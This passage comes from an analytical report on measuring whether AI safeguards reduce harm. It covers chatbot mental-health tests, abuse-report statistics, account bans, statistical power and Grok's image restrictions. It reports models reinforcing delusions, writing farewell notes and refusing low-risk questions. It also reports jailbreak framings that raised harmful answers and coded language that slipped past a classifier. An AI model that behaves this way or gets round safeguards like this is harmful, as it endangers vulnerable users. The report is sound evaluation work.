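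The at-risk users whom a detector misses may be the ones who express distress most indirectly, and a model may misread the same hints. If 60% of the 150 missed users got a bad answer, there would be 225 bad answers among the 1,500 people at risk. The true rate would be 15%, but the company would report 5.7%.

Detection methods do change in practice. In *Beyond Simulations*, Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues (2026) examined 20,000 real conversations with Ash, a mental-health support chatbot, half from September 2025 and half from December. A language model screened every conversation four times for signs of suicide or self-harm, and clinical psychologists reviewed the flagged conversations that Ash's own safety classifier had missed. A September conversation counted as flagged after one positive screening, but a December conversation needed three. The number of flagged conversations fell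 from 576 to 224, and the share of reviewed conversations with real signs of risk rose from 16% to 51%.

The psychologists found three cases in September in which a user mentioned self-harm and got no crisis resources, and none in December. Ash may have improved, but the December review also skipped every conversation with only one or two flags, which could have contained failures. The failure rate also depends on the denominator. The three cases are 0.015% of all 20,000 conversations, 0.38% of the 800 that the screening flagged, and 3.75% of the 80 in which psychologists confirmed a risk that the classifier had missed.

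### When the test changes between announcements

OpenAI warned in October 2025 that its later measurements might not be directly comparable with earlier ones, because its guides and tools would change. A company should correct a bad definition, but a broader definition can lower the undesired-response rate by adding conversations that are easy to answer well, just as extra false alarms do.

The measured share of ChatGPT conversations that concern mental health depends almost entirely on the definition, according to a study of 620,699 public conversations described by the medical reference service epocrates. The share was 0.21% when the study counted only identifiable real people seeking help for a psychological problem. The unit also affects the figure. OpenAI estimates that 0.07% of weekly users, but only 0.01% of messages, show possible signs of psychosis or mania.

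The company's next set of figures shows how hard it is to track progress between announcements. In May, OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) addressed danger that becomes clear only gradually. An ordinary-looking question can mean something different if the same person talked about suicide the day before. OpenAI therefore trained a model to write "safety summaries", short factual notes about earlier warning signs. ChatGPT keeps them for a limited time and uses them only when they are relevant to a serious safety concern.

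OpenAI reported that "safe-response performance" in long single conversations improved by 50% for suicide and self-harm and by 16% for harm to others. When the warning signs were spread over several conversations with GPT-5.5 Instant, by then the default model, the improvements were 39% and 52%, respectively. These results come from internal tests that imitate high-risk situations, and OpenAI gave no starting rates.

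Without a starting rate, "improved by 50%" can mean several things. If the share of safe answers rose by half, that share was at most 67% beforehand, because it cannot exceed 100% afterwards. If the share rose by 50 percentage points, it was at most 50% beforehand. If half of the unsafe answers disappeared, the share of safe answers could have started at any level. Wording can also make the same result look large or small. On the automated suicide test of October 2025, compliant answers rose from 77% to 91%, which is an 18% increase in compliant answers or a 61% fall in noncompliant ones.

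In October, OpenAI had also reported that its latest models were over 95% reliable in long, difficult conversations. A score that high cannot rise by 50%. Unless the 50% refers to a fall in unsafe answers, OpenAI probably used a harder test in May, scored it more strictly, or started from a weaker model. The two announcements alone don't show whether ChatGPT handled long conversations better in May than in October, or by how much.

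The May update included a useful check for side effects. Users had no meaningful preference between ordinary answers written with the summaries and without them. The summaries scored 4.93 out of 5 for relevance but 4.34 for factual accuracy, so some probably contained errors.

### What outside testers found

Independent evidence supports OpenAI's claim that its models' answers have improved. The non-profit research group Transluce published the largest outside test in August 2026. It ran more than 50,000 conversations between 157 simulated users in crisis and 77 model versions from at least eight developers. Automated judges then scored the models' answers for 14 kinds of behaviour. The newest models almost never endorsed or facilitated suicide. They reinforced delusions or mania in roughly 2% to 36% of conversations, depending on the model, compared with 69% to 82% for GPT-4o, Anthropic's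 Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5.

Transluce also found that recent models would still help with creative writing about suicide, and occasionally with farewell notes, even when details suggested that the user was in danger. A single score can hide this weakness. *AI safety gaps* (Fried and Mills, 2026) reports that helpful and harmful behaviour increasingly appear in the same answer. For example, a model may urge someone to seek support and then write the note. That answer would pass a test that checks for a hotline number but fail one that checks whether the model helped with the note.

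The results for teenagers were less favourable. On 18 August 2026, OpenAI launched ChatGPT for Teens, a set of stricter settings, classifiers and parental features for accounts that it knows or suspects belong to 13- to 17-year-olds. Common Sense Media, a non-profit that reviews technology for families, had tested ChatGPT on teenagers' accounts in July and early August, and it ran the same prompts again on the same kinds of accounts after the launch. The *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment*, by Common Sense Media's research arm, the Youth AI Safety Institute, covers more than 4,000 prompts and rates ChatGPT an "Unacceptable Risk" for under-18s.

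Fowler (2026), in *ChatGPT's new teen mode isn't safe. We tested it with 4,000 prompts*, gives the main before-and-after figures. Among prompts that clinical reviewers thought should lead to a crisis resource, the share of answers that named a hotline fell from 33% to 23%. Referrals to a specific medical or mental-health professional fell from 68% to 58%. However, ChatGPT more often encouraged teenagers to talk to a trusted adult, and it refused sexual roleplay.

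Common Sense Media's figures need the same scrutiny as OpenAI's. Chance could explain a fall from 33% to 23% if reviewers had flagged only 100 prompts in each round, but probably not if they had flagged 500. OpenAI may also have changed the underlying model between the two rounds, which would confound the comparison. The results also depend on what counts as a referral. After the launch, about three-quarters of the relevant answers lacked a hotline, but the Youth AI Safety Institute also reports that ChatGPT missed "more than one in four" warranted crisis referrals. These results give very different impressions, but they are compatible if a referral can take some form other than a hotline.

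The pass mark also depends on which mistakes the evaluator considers worse. The Youth AI Safety Institute requires a chatbot to detect at least 95% of clear crisis disclosures because a miss can be fatal, and it explicitly puts catching them ahead of avoiding false alarms. A chatbot could improve a great deal and still fall short of 95%.

The evidence on parental alerts is more direct, because testers can check whether an alert arrived. Testers posing as teenagers discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating on more than a dozen new accounts linked to a parent, sometimes for up to an hour, and no parent got an alert. Fowler counts four alerts across the wider testing, all on accounts with weeks of conversations about sensitive topics. Tech Times UK's *ChatGPT's Teen Safety Test Triggered Just Two Parent Alerts Across 450 Prompts* (2026) gives a lower figure, which presumably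 covers only part of that testing.

OpenAI disputed the findings. After the tests, it disclosed that alerts can take several hours to start working on a newly linked account, which could explain some of the missing alerts. Fowler replied that alerts also failed well after that period.

Safeguards for teenagers don't protect a teenager whom the system classifies as an adult. Over a week, testers sent ChatGPT about 1,000 prompts from accounts registered to adults. The prompts mentioned puberty, middle-school homework and eventually an age of 13, but ChatGPT never switched the accounts to the teen version. If OpenAI calculated an undesired-response rate only for accounts it recognised as teenage, the rate would exclude these conversations.

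A harsher result came out in November. Newsroom America's *OpenAI's Child Safety Promises Fail in 41% of ChatGPT Responses, Report Finds* (2026) summarises *Safety Not Found*, a study in which researchers posed as children. According to the article, 41% of ChatGPT's responses were harmful, and simple tricks to get round the safeguards raised the share to 82%. The article attributes the study to the "Center for Countering Digital Harm". It probably means the Center for Countering Digital Hate, since it credits the same group with *Fake Friend*, which was that organisation's work. Both percentages deserve some caution because the only source here is a second-hand account that seems to get the publisher's name wrong.

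The Center for Countering Digital Hate's *Fake friend* (2025) reports that 638 of 1,200 responses (53%) from OpenAI's model were harmful. The figure of 41% a year later would show that the rate fell only if both studies had used the same prompts, the same definition of harm and the same way of accessing the model.

### Anthropic, Google and Meta

The same questions about baselines apply to other developers' figures. *Mind the Mitigation Gap* (Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2025) compares what several companies had reported about dangerous capabilities by July 2025. OpenAI published results for o1 with and without safeguards. Anthropic tested versions of Claude 3 and 3.5 that rarely refuse. Those tests indicate how dangerous the models could be without refusal training, but not how well that training works. Google's report on Gemini 1.5 gave results only for the model with safeguards in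 place.

Meta said it detected no "meaningful uplift" in what malicious people could do with Llama 3.1. This claim is about marginal risk and provides little evidence about any safeguard.

Bowen and colleagues also ran a small test, in which GPT-4o complied with about half of a set of dangerous chemistry requests, while o1, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro each complied with fewer than 15%. But Gemini answered only 45% of a set of chemistry questions correctly, compared with 70% to 75% for the two OpenAI models. A low compliance rate is less reassuring if the model knows less, because the same safeguard might not work in a more capable successor.

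Later tests of mental-health conversations found weaknesses common to several companies' chatbots. Common Sense Media (2025) tested ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Meta AI, and found that responses to suicidal thoughts had improved significantly but that the chatbots still missed signs of other conditions, such as eating disorders and psychosis. Axios' *AI chatbots struggle with subtle mental health cues* (2026) covers a test by the company Mpathic, in which 50 clinicians designed 300 role-played conversations about suicide. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored highest, but the six models generally handled explicit statements better than ambiguous ones. *AI Chatbots Often Fail To Help Users in Mental-Health Crisis* (Nix, October 2026) reports new research in which chatbots were good at spotting distress but often failed to direct people to help. A company that measures only explicit cases would therefore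 overstate how well its product handles these conversations.

### Scripted tests and real conversations

A scripted test can give two models the same prompts, so differences in their answers cannot come from differences in their users. Real traffic does not allow this comparison because each user's conversation is different. Scripted tests also let researchers study rare and dangerous situations without exposing anyone to a bad answer, and they can include deliberate attempts to defeat a safeguard.

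However, a script cannot show how often a situation arises, and its author may not anticipate how people actually talk. One Ash user in the study by Stamatis and colleagues had invented a code of shapes and colours for self-harm and levels of danger. Ash's safety classifier missed the later messages written in this code, but the chatbot interpreted them correctly and offered crisis resources.

Stamatis and colleagues gave several models ten prompts about self-harm and suicide, 100 times each. GPT-5 gave harmful answers 12% of the time, GPT-5.1 44% and GPT-5.2 29%, which makes the newer models look worse. On a different test of plainly unsafe requests, all three scored 100%. Each harmful-answer rate is based on 1,000 answers, but repeating the same ten prompts did not make them more varied, and the models might have ranked differently on another ten.

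A safety figure can also mislead because of what it counts as a failure. Stamatis and colleagues write that Ash was much less likely than general-purpose models to produce "enabling or harmful content" on suicide and self-harm, with rates of 0.4% to 11.27% against 29.0% to 54.4%. The upper figures, 11.27% for Ash and 54.4% for GPT-5, are the shares of 30 suicide-related questions that each answered directly. Some of those questions are harmless, such as which US state has the highest suicide rate, and one is about how to help a suicidal friend. GPT-5 answered all of the lowest-risk questions, while Ash answered only 5% of them. On the six most dangerous questions, GPT-5 gave no direct answers and Ash gave almost none. Most of the apparent safety gap on this test therefore comes from questions that a good chatbot should perhaps answer.

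Ash gave harmful answers to 0.4% of the scripted self-harm prompts, and to 10% when the tester added that the request was for a presentation. The failure rate in real conversations was much lower, at three in 20,000. Comparing this with the scripted results is unfair, because most real conversations have nothing to do with self-harm and the scripted tests used Ash without the separate classifier that protects its real users. The psychologists also saw only the conversations that automated screening had flagged, so three is a minimum. Four of the six researchers work for Slingshot AI, the company behind Ash, and have an interest in a low number.

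Many outside tests reach a model through the developer interface, where the app's own instructions and filters may be missing. Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026) therefore tested both the developer interface and the consumer app in *LLM Spirals of Delusion*. Transluce compared the two routes and found that the consumer apps were not generally safer, apart from showing banners with crisis resources. Researchers have also tried to make the test scripts more realistic. Moore, Mock and colleagues (2026) test models on real transcripts from people who reported psychological harm, and OpenAI and Anthropic gave Transluce anonymised patterns from a week of chats to help it design its simulated users.

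Even when test conversations are more realistic, grading a chatbot's answers does not show how they affect the people who read them. Only half of the 14 behaviours that Transluce scored have a well-understood effect on people in crisis. According to *Independent Clinical Evaluation of General-Purpose LLM Responses to Signals of Suicide Risk* (2025), a chatbot that withdraws from a conversation about suicide may leave the user feeling abandoned and discourage them from seeking help, even though a cautious refusal might pass many safety tests.

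One of Ash's three recorded failures shows the opposite possibility. The chatbot talked a user through an urge to self-harm but did not give a hotline number, so the researchers counted the conversation as a miss. The user later commented that the urge had gone away.

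## Which records of real harm could reveal an effect?

To know whether a safeguard reduced harm, evaluators need records of what happened to people. Such records exist, but most serve other purposes, such as catching offenders or running hospitals.

A record can be useful even if it misses most cases. Let H be the true number of harmful events in a period, and s the share of them that enter the record. The expected count is C = s × H, so between two periods it changes by

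C₂ / C₁ = (s₂ / s₁) × (H₂ / H₁)

Whether a record includes a steady share of cases matters more than how large that share is. If a record always includes 1% of cases, a 20% fall in harm will appear as a 20% fall in the count, apart from chance. But if harm falls by 20% while the share recorded rises from 4% to 5%, the count stays the same, because 0.8 × 1.25 = 1.

Nobody knows the true totals, so the last column of this table gives only rough judgments.

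| Record | Who reports | What triggers an entry | Share of harm it probably includes |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Database | Volunteers and editors | A news story that somebody submits | Very small |
| OECD incident monitor | Software that scans the news | Press coverage of an event | Small |
| Child-abuse reports to NCMEC, a US clearinghouse | Mainly technology companies | A company becomes aware of suspected abuse | High for known images on services that scan for them, low elsewhere |
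| Counts of banned accounts | The AI company | A detector or investigator finds a breach of the rules | Unknown, and it changes with the detector |
| Threat reports | The AI company | Investigators find a case worth publishing | Very small |
| Fraud complaints | Victims | A victim notices the fraud and decides to complain | A minority of frauds, usually with no sign of whether AI played a part |
| Emergency visits | Hospitals | Someone comes in for treatment | Most serious injuries, but rarely with any note of AI use |
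| Death records | Doctors and coroners | A death | Nearly all deaths, but rarely with any note of AI use |

### Incident databases

The AI Incident Database is a non-profit collection of cases in which an AI system caused harm or nearly did. Hoffmann's *The Mechanisms of AI Harm* (2025) reports that it held more than 1,200 cases by October 2025, 279 of them added that year. The OECD's AI incident monitor relies on software instead of volunteers. According to the *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, it uses a news service that processes over 150,000 articles a day and groups those about the same event.

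Both depend on what journalists cover. *From Incidents to Insights* (2025) adds that only a very small fraction of the incidents in the media reach the AI Incident Database, and nearly all of those that do come from reports in English. Slow harms seldom make the news. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), a study of 1,331 incidents involving children, gives the example of growing dependence on a chatbot, which rarely produces a distinct event that anyone could report.

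*A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) describes the route into a public database as a series of filters. Somebody has to recognise that AI was involved, the case has to reach a person who reports it, the database has to pick up the report, and the case has to fit the database's definition. Suppose that 50%, 10%, 20% and 80% of cases pass these four filters in turn. Then 8 in every 1,000 cases enter the database. If a scandal raises the second figure from 10% to 15%, the database will grow 50% faster with no change in harm.

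The bias can also lower the number of recorded incidents. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) notes that public attention brings in more reports, but that individual incidents may attract less coverage as AI becomes routine. It considers the second effect much stronger. A fall in recorded incidents could therefore mean that a safeguard worked or that the press covered a smaller share of incidents.

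Comparing companies by their incident counts is also unreliable. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026) warns that incident databases overrepresent large, English-speaking companies, so a popular chatbot may have more entries than an obscure one only because more reporters watch it. These databases are better suited to studying how harm comes about, as Hoffmann does.

### The 2025 surge in reports to NCMEC

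The National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC) runs the CyberTipline, which collects reports of suspected child sexual exploitation and makes them available to police. US law requires technology companies to report abuse material they become aware of, so a company that scans more files will usually report more. NCMEC's *2025 CyberTipline Report* counts 21.3 million reports for the year. Five companies filed more than 75% of them, so a change in one company's practice can move the national total.

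Reports linked to generative AI rose from 4,700 in 2023 to 67,000 in 2024. NCMEC's *The Work Never Stops* (2026) puts the 2025 figure at more than 1.5 million. Amazon filed 1.1 million of these after scanning images and videos from the public web before training its models on them. Amazon's reports concerned material already on the web, not anything a user had done with an AI system.

Amazon filed 1,098,047 such reports, but after human review it concluded that 99.60% were false positives. It confirmed 4,376 and retracted the rest. NCMEC's *Generative AI (GAI)*, a web page of running totals, now gives the 2025 figure as "more than 400,000". Amazon's scan therefore accounted for roughly three-quarters of the apparent rise between 2024 and 2025.

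Amazon filed 380,000 of the 485,000 AI-related reports in the first half of 2025. The public misread these numbers for months, and a *New York Times* headline that July said AI-generated abuse images were flooding the internet. Pfefferkorn, in *Letter to NCMEC about AI-CSAM Report Statistics*, blames the design of the reporting form, which has a single checkbox marked "Generative AI". Companies tick it for newly generated images, for old images in training data, and for text requests that produced no image.

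The reports from OpenAI, the second-largest source, are similarly ambiguous. OpenAI filed 75,027 reports in total in that half-year, almost exactly the number that the newspaper counted as AI-related. The AI total apparently included everything OpenAI reported, including any existing images that users had uploaded. Amazon and OpenAI together filed about 94% of the reports counted in the headline figure.

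Without Amazon's retracted reports, the total still rose about sixfold in a year. Some of that increase is probably real, but more than 200,000 of the remaining reports do not show how anyone used AI, and only about 7,000 clearly concern users who generated or possessed AI-made abuse material. Another 30,000 concern attempts to generate it from an uploaded file and a text prompt. A company may report an attempt whether or not its filter blocked the image, so a filter that blocked every image could leave the number of reports unchanged, and a filter that recognised more requests could raise it. The same applies to the 126,597 reports that OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* lists for the first half of 2026, up 69% in a year.

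The Internet Watch Foundation, a British hotline, provides better evidence of real growth because Amazon's scan could not have affected it. *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%* (Pandey, 2026) reports that the hotline identified 6,310 AI-generated abuse images in the first half of 2026, compared with 4,512 in all of 2025. This count also depends on how hard the hotline's analysts look.

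A new law can change the share of cases that enter a record even more abruptly than a new scan can. In 2024, the United States began requiring companies to report child sex trafficking as well as abuse images. Platforms filed 8,480 trafficking reports in 2023 and 105,877 in 2025. NCMEC attributes the increase to the law and considers the new figure closer to the truth.

### Account bans and threat reports

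AI companies also count the accounts they close. Anthropic reported 1.1 million bans for the second half of 2024 (Anthropic, 2025) and ten times as many for the first half of 2026 (Anthropic, 2026).

| Period | Accounts banned | Appeals | Bans reversed | Share of appeals that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 4% |
| January–June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | 1,000 | 3% |
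| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3% |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 11% |

The latest jump in bans, from 1.45 million to 11.4 million, could mean that misuse grew nearly eightfold. It could also mean that 15 million accounts broke the rules in both periods and that Anthropic went from detecting 10% of them to detecting 76%. The number of bans is consistent with both explanations, so it can't show whether safeguards are struggling with more abuse or have improved enormously.

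The number of bans could also have risen for other reasons. A person who opens a new account after every ban adds to the total each time. The share of successful appeals more than tripled, which suggests that Anthropic banned more people by mistake, unless it became more lenient in reviewing appeals. Anthropic also widened its stated grounds for a ban. In August 2025, it referred only to violations of its Usage Policy, but by January 2026 it had added its terms of service and its policy on which countries it serves, and someone who uses Claude from an unsupported country may not harm anyone.

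Enforcement is partly a business decision. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Misuse Enforcement May Weigh on Revenue Growth* (2026), Anthropic estimated in a filing for its stock-market listing that customers who broke its rules brought in 5% to 7% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026. Anthropic also said that tighter restrictions could slow its growth.

Publishing results separately for each detection method makes such counts easier to interpret. Anthropic sent NCMEC 613 pieces of content in the first half of 2025, when it only compared uploads with digital fingerprints of known abuse images. It then added classifiers that can recognise new images, and in the first half of 2026 it filed 15,079 reports. Anthropic attributes 12,614 of those reports to fingerprint matches and only 2,018 to its classifier for new material, so most of the increase must have a cause other than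 the classifiers. Possible causes include more uploads of known images, wider scanning, and the change from counting pieces of content to counting reports.

Threat reports describe individual cases in far more detail, but the companies choose which cases to include. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers December 2025 to August 2026 and says its cases "aren't typical misuse" but the most notable and novel. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) counts over 40 networks disrupted since February 2024. That number depends on both how many networks existed and how many investigations OpenAI had the staff and tips to complete.

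*Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) comes closer to a statistical series. Guru and colleagues scored 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. The share that posed at least a medium risk rose from 33% in the first six months to 56% in the second. They acknowledge that better detection may have contributed. They also selected accounts with enough detail to analyse, and investigators probably gather more detail on dangerous accounts. If investigators became more thorough in such cases during the year, the share would rise even if attackers behaved as before.

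### Complaints, emergency visits and deaths

Records kept outside the technology industry measure harm itself, and an AI company cannot change them by adjusting a detector. But they seldom show whether AI played a part.

Many fraud victims don't complain to the police or a consumer agency because they are embarrassed or expect nothing to come of it, and some never discover the fraud. Those who do complain usually cannot tell whether a person or a chatbot wrote the message that deceived them. Publicity and easier online forms can increase the number of complaints even if fraud has not increased.

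Hospitals treat most serious injuries, regardless of news coverage, but staff may record self-harm as an accident and have little reason to ask about chatbots. Death records are even more complete, but a coroner may take months to decide whether a death was a suicide, and may learn about a chatbot only if relatives or police search the person's phone. After a widely reported lawsuit, more relatives will search, so the number of deaths with a known link to a chatbot will rise even if chatbots are involved in no more deaths than before.

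### How many cases an evaluator needs

Even a steady record may contain too few cases to reveal an effect. If events occur independently and at a constant rate, their number follows a Poisson distribution, in which the variance equals the mean. Suppose a safeguard cuts the expected number of events from λ in one period to rλ in the next, which is equally long. The difference between the two counts then has mean λ(1 − r) and standard deviation √(λ(1 + r)).

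Researchers usually want an 80% chance of detecting a real effect, which they call 80% power, and at most a 5% chance of announcing an effect when there is none. To meet both standards, the expected difference has to be about 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.8 standard deviations. Solving for λ gives

λ ≈ 7.85 × (1 + r) / (1 − r)²

For a 20% fall, r is 0.8 and λ is about 350. The table applies this formula to records of three sizes. The middle row uses a real figure from NCMEC, which says that more than 275 direct victims of AI-generated abuse material were identified in 2024 and 2025, or about 138 a year.

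| Cases in the first year | Chance of detecting a 20% fall in the second year | Smallest fall detectable with 80% power | Time needed on each side of the change to detect a 20% fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 13% | 60% | 12 years |
| 138 | 42% | 31% | 2.6 years |
| 3,000 | Almost 100% | 7% | 6 weeks |

With 30 cases a year, an evaluator will almost certainly miss a safeguard that prevents a fifth of the harm. A statistically significant result would also be misleading. If the first year had exactly 30 cases, the second would need 16 or fewer to reach significance, a fall of at least 47%, which is more than twice the true effect. More data from before the change helps somewhat, but even an evaluator who knew the earlier rate perfectly would need about six years of data after the change to detect the effect.

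Clustering increases the number of cases an evaluator needs. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* notes that a single product can generate many incidents. If cases always came in groups of four, for example because each offender targeted four victims, an evaluator would need about 1,400 cases in the first period instead of 350.

With thousands of cases, chance is a minor problem and bias is the main one. A record with 3,000 cases a year can reveal a 7% change, but a rise from 4% to 4.3% in the share of cases that get recorded would produce a change of about that size. The change would then be statistically significant even if only reporting had changed.

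Large totals can also hide an effect. Suppose a country has 50,000 suicides a year, 500 of them after conversations with a chatbot made matters worse, and a safeguard prevents 100 of those 500. That would be a major achievement, but it would lower the national total by only 0.2%. Chance typically moves that total by more than 200 from year to year. By the formula above, detecting the effect would take nearly 4 million deaths in each period, so each period would have to last 78 years. Evaluators would instead have to know which of the people who died had used the chatbot.

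### Catastrophes that have not happened

The count so far is zero for the worst harms, such as a pandemic started with an AI system's help. If each of n independent trials has probability p of ending in catastrophe, the probability of seeing none is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives an upper bound on p of about 3/n, at 95% confidence.

This "rule of three" is only as good as the count of trials. A billion conversations about homework are not a billion trials of a safeguard against biological weapons. The relevant trials are serious attempts by people who might have succeeded without the safeguard. If there have been 100 and all failed, the true success rate could still be as high as 3%. If there have been ten, it could be 26%. (The approximation gives 30% here, because it is less accurate when n is small.)

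The bound also applies only to the rate with the safeguard in place, not the rate without it. Suppose the yearly risk of a catastrophe is 1% without a safeguard and 0.1% with it. The chance of five years with no catastrophe is then 95.1% without the safeguard and 99.5% with it. Five such years are therefore only about 1.05 times as likely if the safeguard works, which is hardly any evidence that it does. It would take about 250 years with no catastrophe to favour a working safeguard by ten to one.

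In its September 2026 threat report, Anthropic reported finding no malicious cyber activity on its Claude Fable or Mythos models, which it says have safeguards that greatly reduce their ability to perform harmful cyber tasks. The safeguards may well be the reason, but attackers may also have preferred models that were cheaper or easier to access, or Anthropic may have missed some attacks. To tell which explanation is right, an outsider would at least need to know how many attackers tried.

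### Near misses and substitute outcomes

Near misses can supply some of that missing information. Anthropic has blocked research that could have led to biological weapons, according to an Associated Press story carried by WDBO, a Florida radio station. Unlike a selection of striking cases, a full count of such attempts that records how far each one got would give evaluators a value for n and show which layer of protection stopped each attempt.

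Near misses are also more common than disasters, which improves statistical power. Expected harm is the number of dangerous attempts multiplied by the chance that each succeeds, and a safeguard can change either. If a company improves its detector, it will record more attempts even as fewer succeed. The company could therefore be wrong to interpret the rise as a failure, or a later fall as a success.

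Evaluators often use other intermediate outcomes, such as the undesired-response rate, as proxies for the harm itself. Another proxy would be the number of users who call a crisis line. Proxies closer to the harm are usually more trustworthy but rarer. Of the 832 accounts that Guru and colleagues studied, 560 used Claude to develop malware, but only 54 used it to move through a network they had already broken into. If these were complete yearly counts, the smallest detectable fall would be about 16% for malware development and about 47% for movement through a network, which is much closer to actual damage.

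For a proxy to be reliable, it must predict harm, and the safeguard's effect on harm must also pass through it. For example, irregular heartbeats after a heart attack predict death, so doctors prescribed drugs that suppress them. In a later randomised experiment, the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial, two of these drugs suppressed the irregular beats, but more patients died taking them than taking a placebo.

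A filter can also mislead evaluators, though less dramatically, if it mostly turns away people who would have done no harm, as the fraud filter in the first section does. The number of people using Claude to write malware could then fall by a third while the number of victims stayed the same.

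## Can a before-and-after comparison show that a restriction worked?

The simplest way to use a record of harm is to compare the figures from before and after a safeguard began. This comparison treats the earlier figure as the counterfactual, which assumes that nothing else would have changed it. The restrictions on Grok's image tool in January 2026 show how much the comparison depends on that assumption.

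Grok is a chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, which also owned the social network X. Grok has a public account there, and anyone could reply to a stranger's photograph, ask Grok to put the person in a bikini, and have the account post the altered picture. AI Forensics, a European non-profit, sampled the account's images before and after X restricted the tool. Its *AI-generated Image Abuse* (2026) reports that 53% of the images from 25 December to 1 January showed people in "minimal attire", such as underwear or bikinis. On 13 and 14 January, after the restriction, the share was below 10%.

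### What happened between the two measurements

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 25 December–1 January | Period of the first sample |
| 31 December | Musk posts a Grok picture of himself in a bikini, and requests surge |
| 3 January | Musk warns that people who make illegal content with Grok will face consequences |
| 8 or 9 January | X limits image generation through the Grok account to paying users |
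| 10–11 January | Indonesia blocks Grok, followed by Malaysia |
| 12 January | Ofcom, the British communications regulator, opens an investigation |
| 13–14 January | Period of the second sample |
| 14 or 15 January | X announces technical measures against undressing real people |

The double dates reflect small disagreements between sources, perhaps because of time zones. *Musk's xAI curbs sexually explicit image generation in Grok* (Kapoor, 2026) dates X's announcement to Wednesday 14 January, and AI Forensics dates it to the 15th.

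On either date, X announced the measures during or after the second sample, so the announcement can't explain the fall. But the measures may have started earlier. Peters (2026), in *X claims it has stopped Grok from undressing people*, notes that they matched changes the *Telegraph* had reported on 13 January, when Grok began to censor its responses to prompts such as "put her in a bikini". According to Kapoor, the European Commission had also acknowledged "additional measures" by X before the announcement. X had therefore probably switched on at least some of its technical measures by the 13th, but it did not say when. An evaluator who used the announcement as the starting date would wrongly treat most or all of the second sample as coming from before the change.

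Other events could have lowered the share. The blocks in Indonesia and Malaysia removed some users. Musk's warning and the official investigations may have deterred others. A British law making it a crime to create intimate deepfakes without consent was due to take effect that week, and it may have had the same effect. Some people may have lost interest. The difference between the two figures combines all these effects.

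### What the fall in the share supports

Chance is very unlikely to explain so large a fall. AI Forensics does not give the size of its second sample, but even with only 100 images, a share of 10% would have a margin of error of about six percentage points. The first sample contained 20,000 images that Grok made for 8,500 users. *Grok Unleashed* (Bouchaud, 2026) reports that one of Google's Gemini models classified them and that a manual check of 100 images gave similar proportions. Bouchaud does not claim that the collection was exhaustive.

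There is also good evidence that Grok itself began to respond differently. Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026) report in *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, a *New York Times* investigation, that after X's announcement Grok largely ignored requests to dress women in bikinis. A change in who was asking can't explain a different response to the same kind of request. But Grok still put women in leotards and one-piece bathing suits. If the classifier did not count these as minimal attire, the share could fall even though some victims were treated much the same.

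It is harder to say how much of the fall the technical measures caused, because the users changed too. Verified accounts, which on X belong mostly to paying subscribers, had generated 22% of the images before the paywall and generated virtually all of them afterwards. Suppose that minimal attire had always appeared in 10% of the verified users' images and 65% of everyone else's. The combined share before the paywall would have been

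0.22 × 10% + 0.78 × 65% ≈ 53%

The paywall alone would then have cut the share to 10%, even without technical measures or any change in the remaining users' behaviour. Nothing suggests that paying users were that restrained, and some people may have subscribed in order to keep making these pictures. AI Forensics probably has the data to check this by calculating the December share separately for verified and unverified accounts.

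The share of images showing minimal attire also differs from the number of such images. Conger and colleagues found that Grok posted more than 4.4 million images in the nine days from 31 December to 8 January, or about 490,000 a day. The table starts from that figure and shows what different restrictions could have done. It assumes that 53% of images showed minimal attire throughout the surge and that the remaining users kept making requests at the same rate.

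| Hypothetical case | Images a day | Share in minimal attire | Number in minimal attire |
|---|---|---|---|
| The surge, with no restriction | 490,000 | 53% | 260,000 |
| Paywall only, paying users like everyone else | 108,000 | 53% | 57,000 |
| Paywall only, paying users already at 10% | 108,000 | 10% | 11,000 |
| Technical block only | 256,000 | 10% | 26,000 |
| Paywall and technical block, paying users like everyone else | 56,000 | 10% | 5,700 |

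If paying users behaved like everyone else, a paywall would prevent 78% of the revealing images without changing the share of images that are revealing. A technical block would have to stop about 90% of revealing images to bring that share from 53% down to 10%, because each refusal also reduces the total number of images. Comparing the share before and after would therefore show no effect from the paywall and understate the effect of the block.

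Three different cases would each produce a share of 10%. Almost all the later images came from verified accounts, so a technical block alone cannot explain the 10% share. The total number of images on 13 January would help to decide between the other two cases, since it would be about 108,000 if the paywall was the only cause and 56,000 if a block also contributed. That total would also depend on how fast interest was fading.

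Both samples covered only the public account, and people could still use Grok in other ways. Matthews (2026) reports that the *Washington Times* found free users could still alter pictures on X on 15 January by clicking an edit button. Reuters had nine reporters upload photographs of themselves to the private chatbot. Grok complied with 45 of their 55 requests for sexualised versions between 14 and 16 January, according to the Ukrainian news site dev.ua.

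Grok's website and app also produced pictures that were more explicit than those from the account on X, including full nudity. AI Forensics analysed 2,000 conversations with Grok and found that the overwhelming majority of the content showed nudity or sexual activity. Desmarais, in *Elon Musk’s Grok still being used to generate explicit images*, dates this analysis to 19 January, five days after X's announcement. The analysis shows that the restrictions had not ended such use, but without an earlier comparable measurement, it cannot show whether that use had risen or fallen.

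The evidence therefore supports only the narrow claim that, by mid-January, a much smaller share of the images from Grok's public account were revealing, and that the account was probably producing far fewer revealing images. The Irish Examiner's *Grok still produces sexualized images* carried a later Reuters test, which also found that the account no longer produced "the same flood". None of this measures harm to the people in the pictures, some of whom had asked for them, while others had found an altered photograph of themselves under their own post. A fall in new images also doesn't remove the old ones, most of which were still online when Bouchaud checked in early January.

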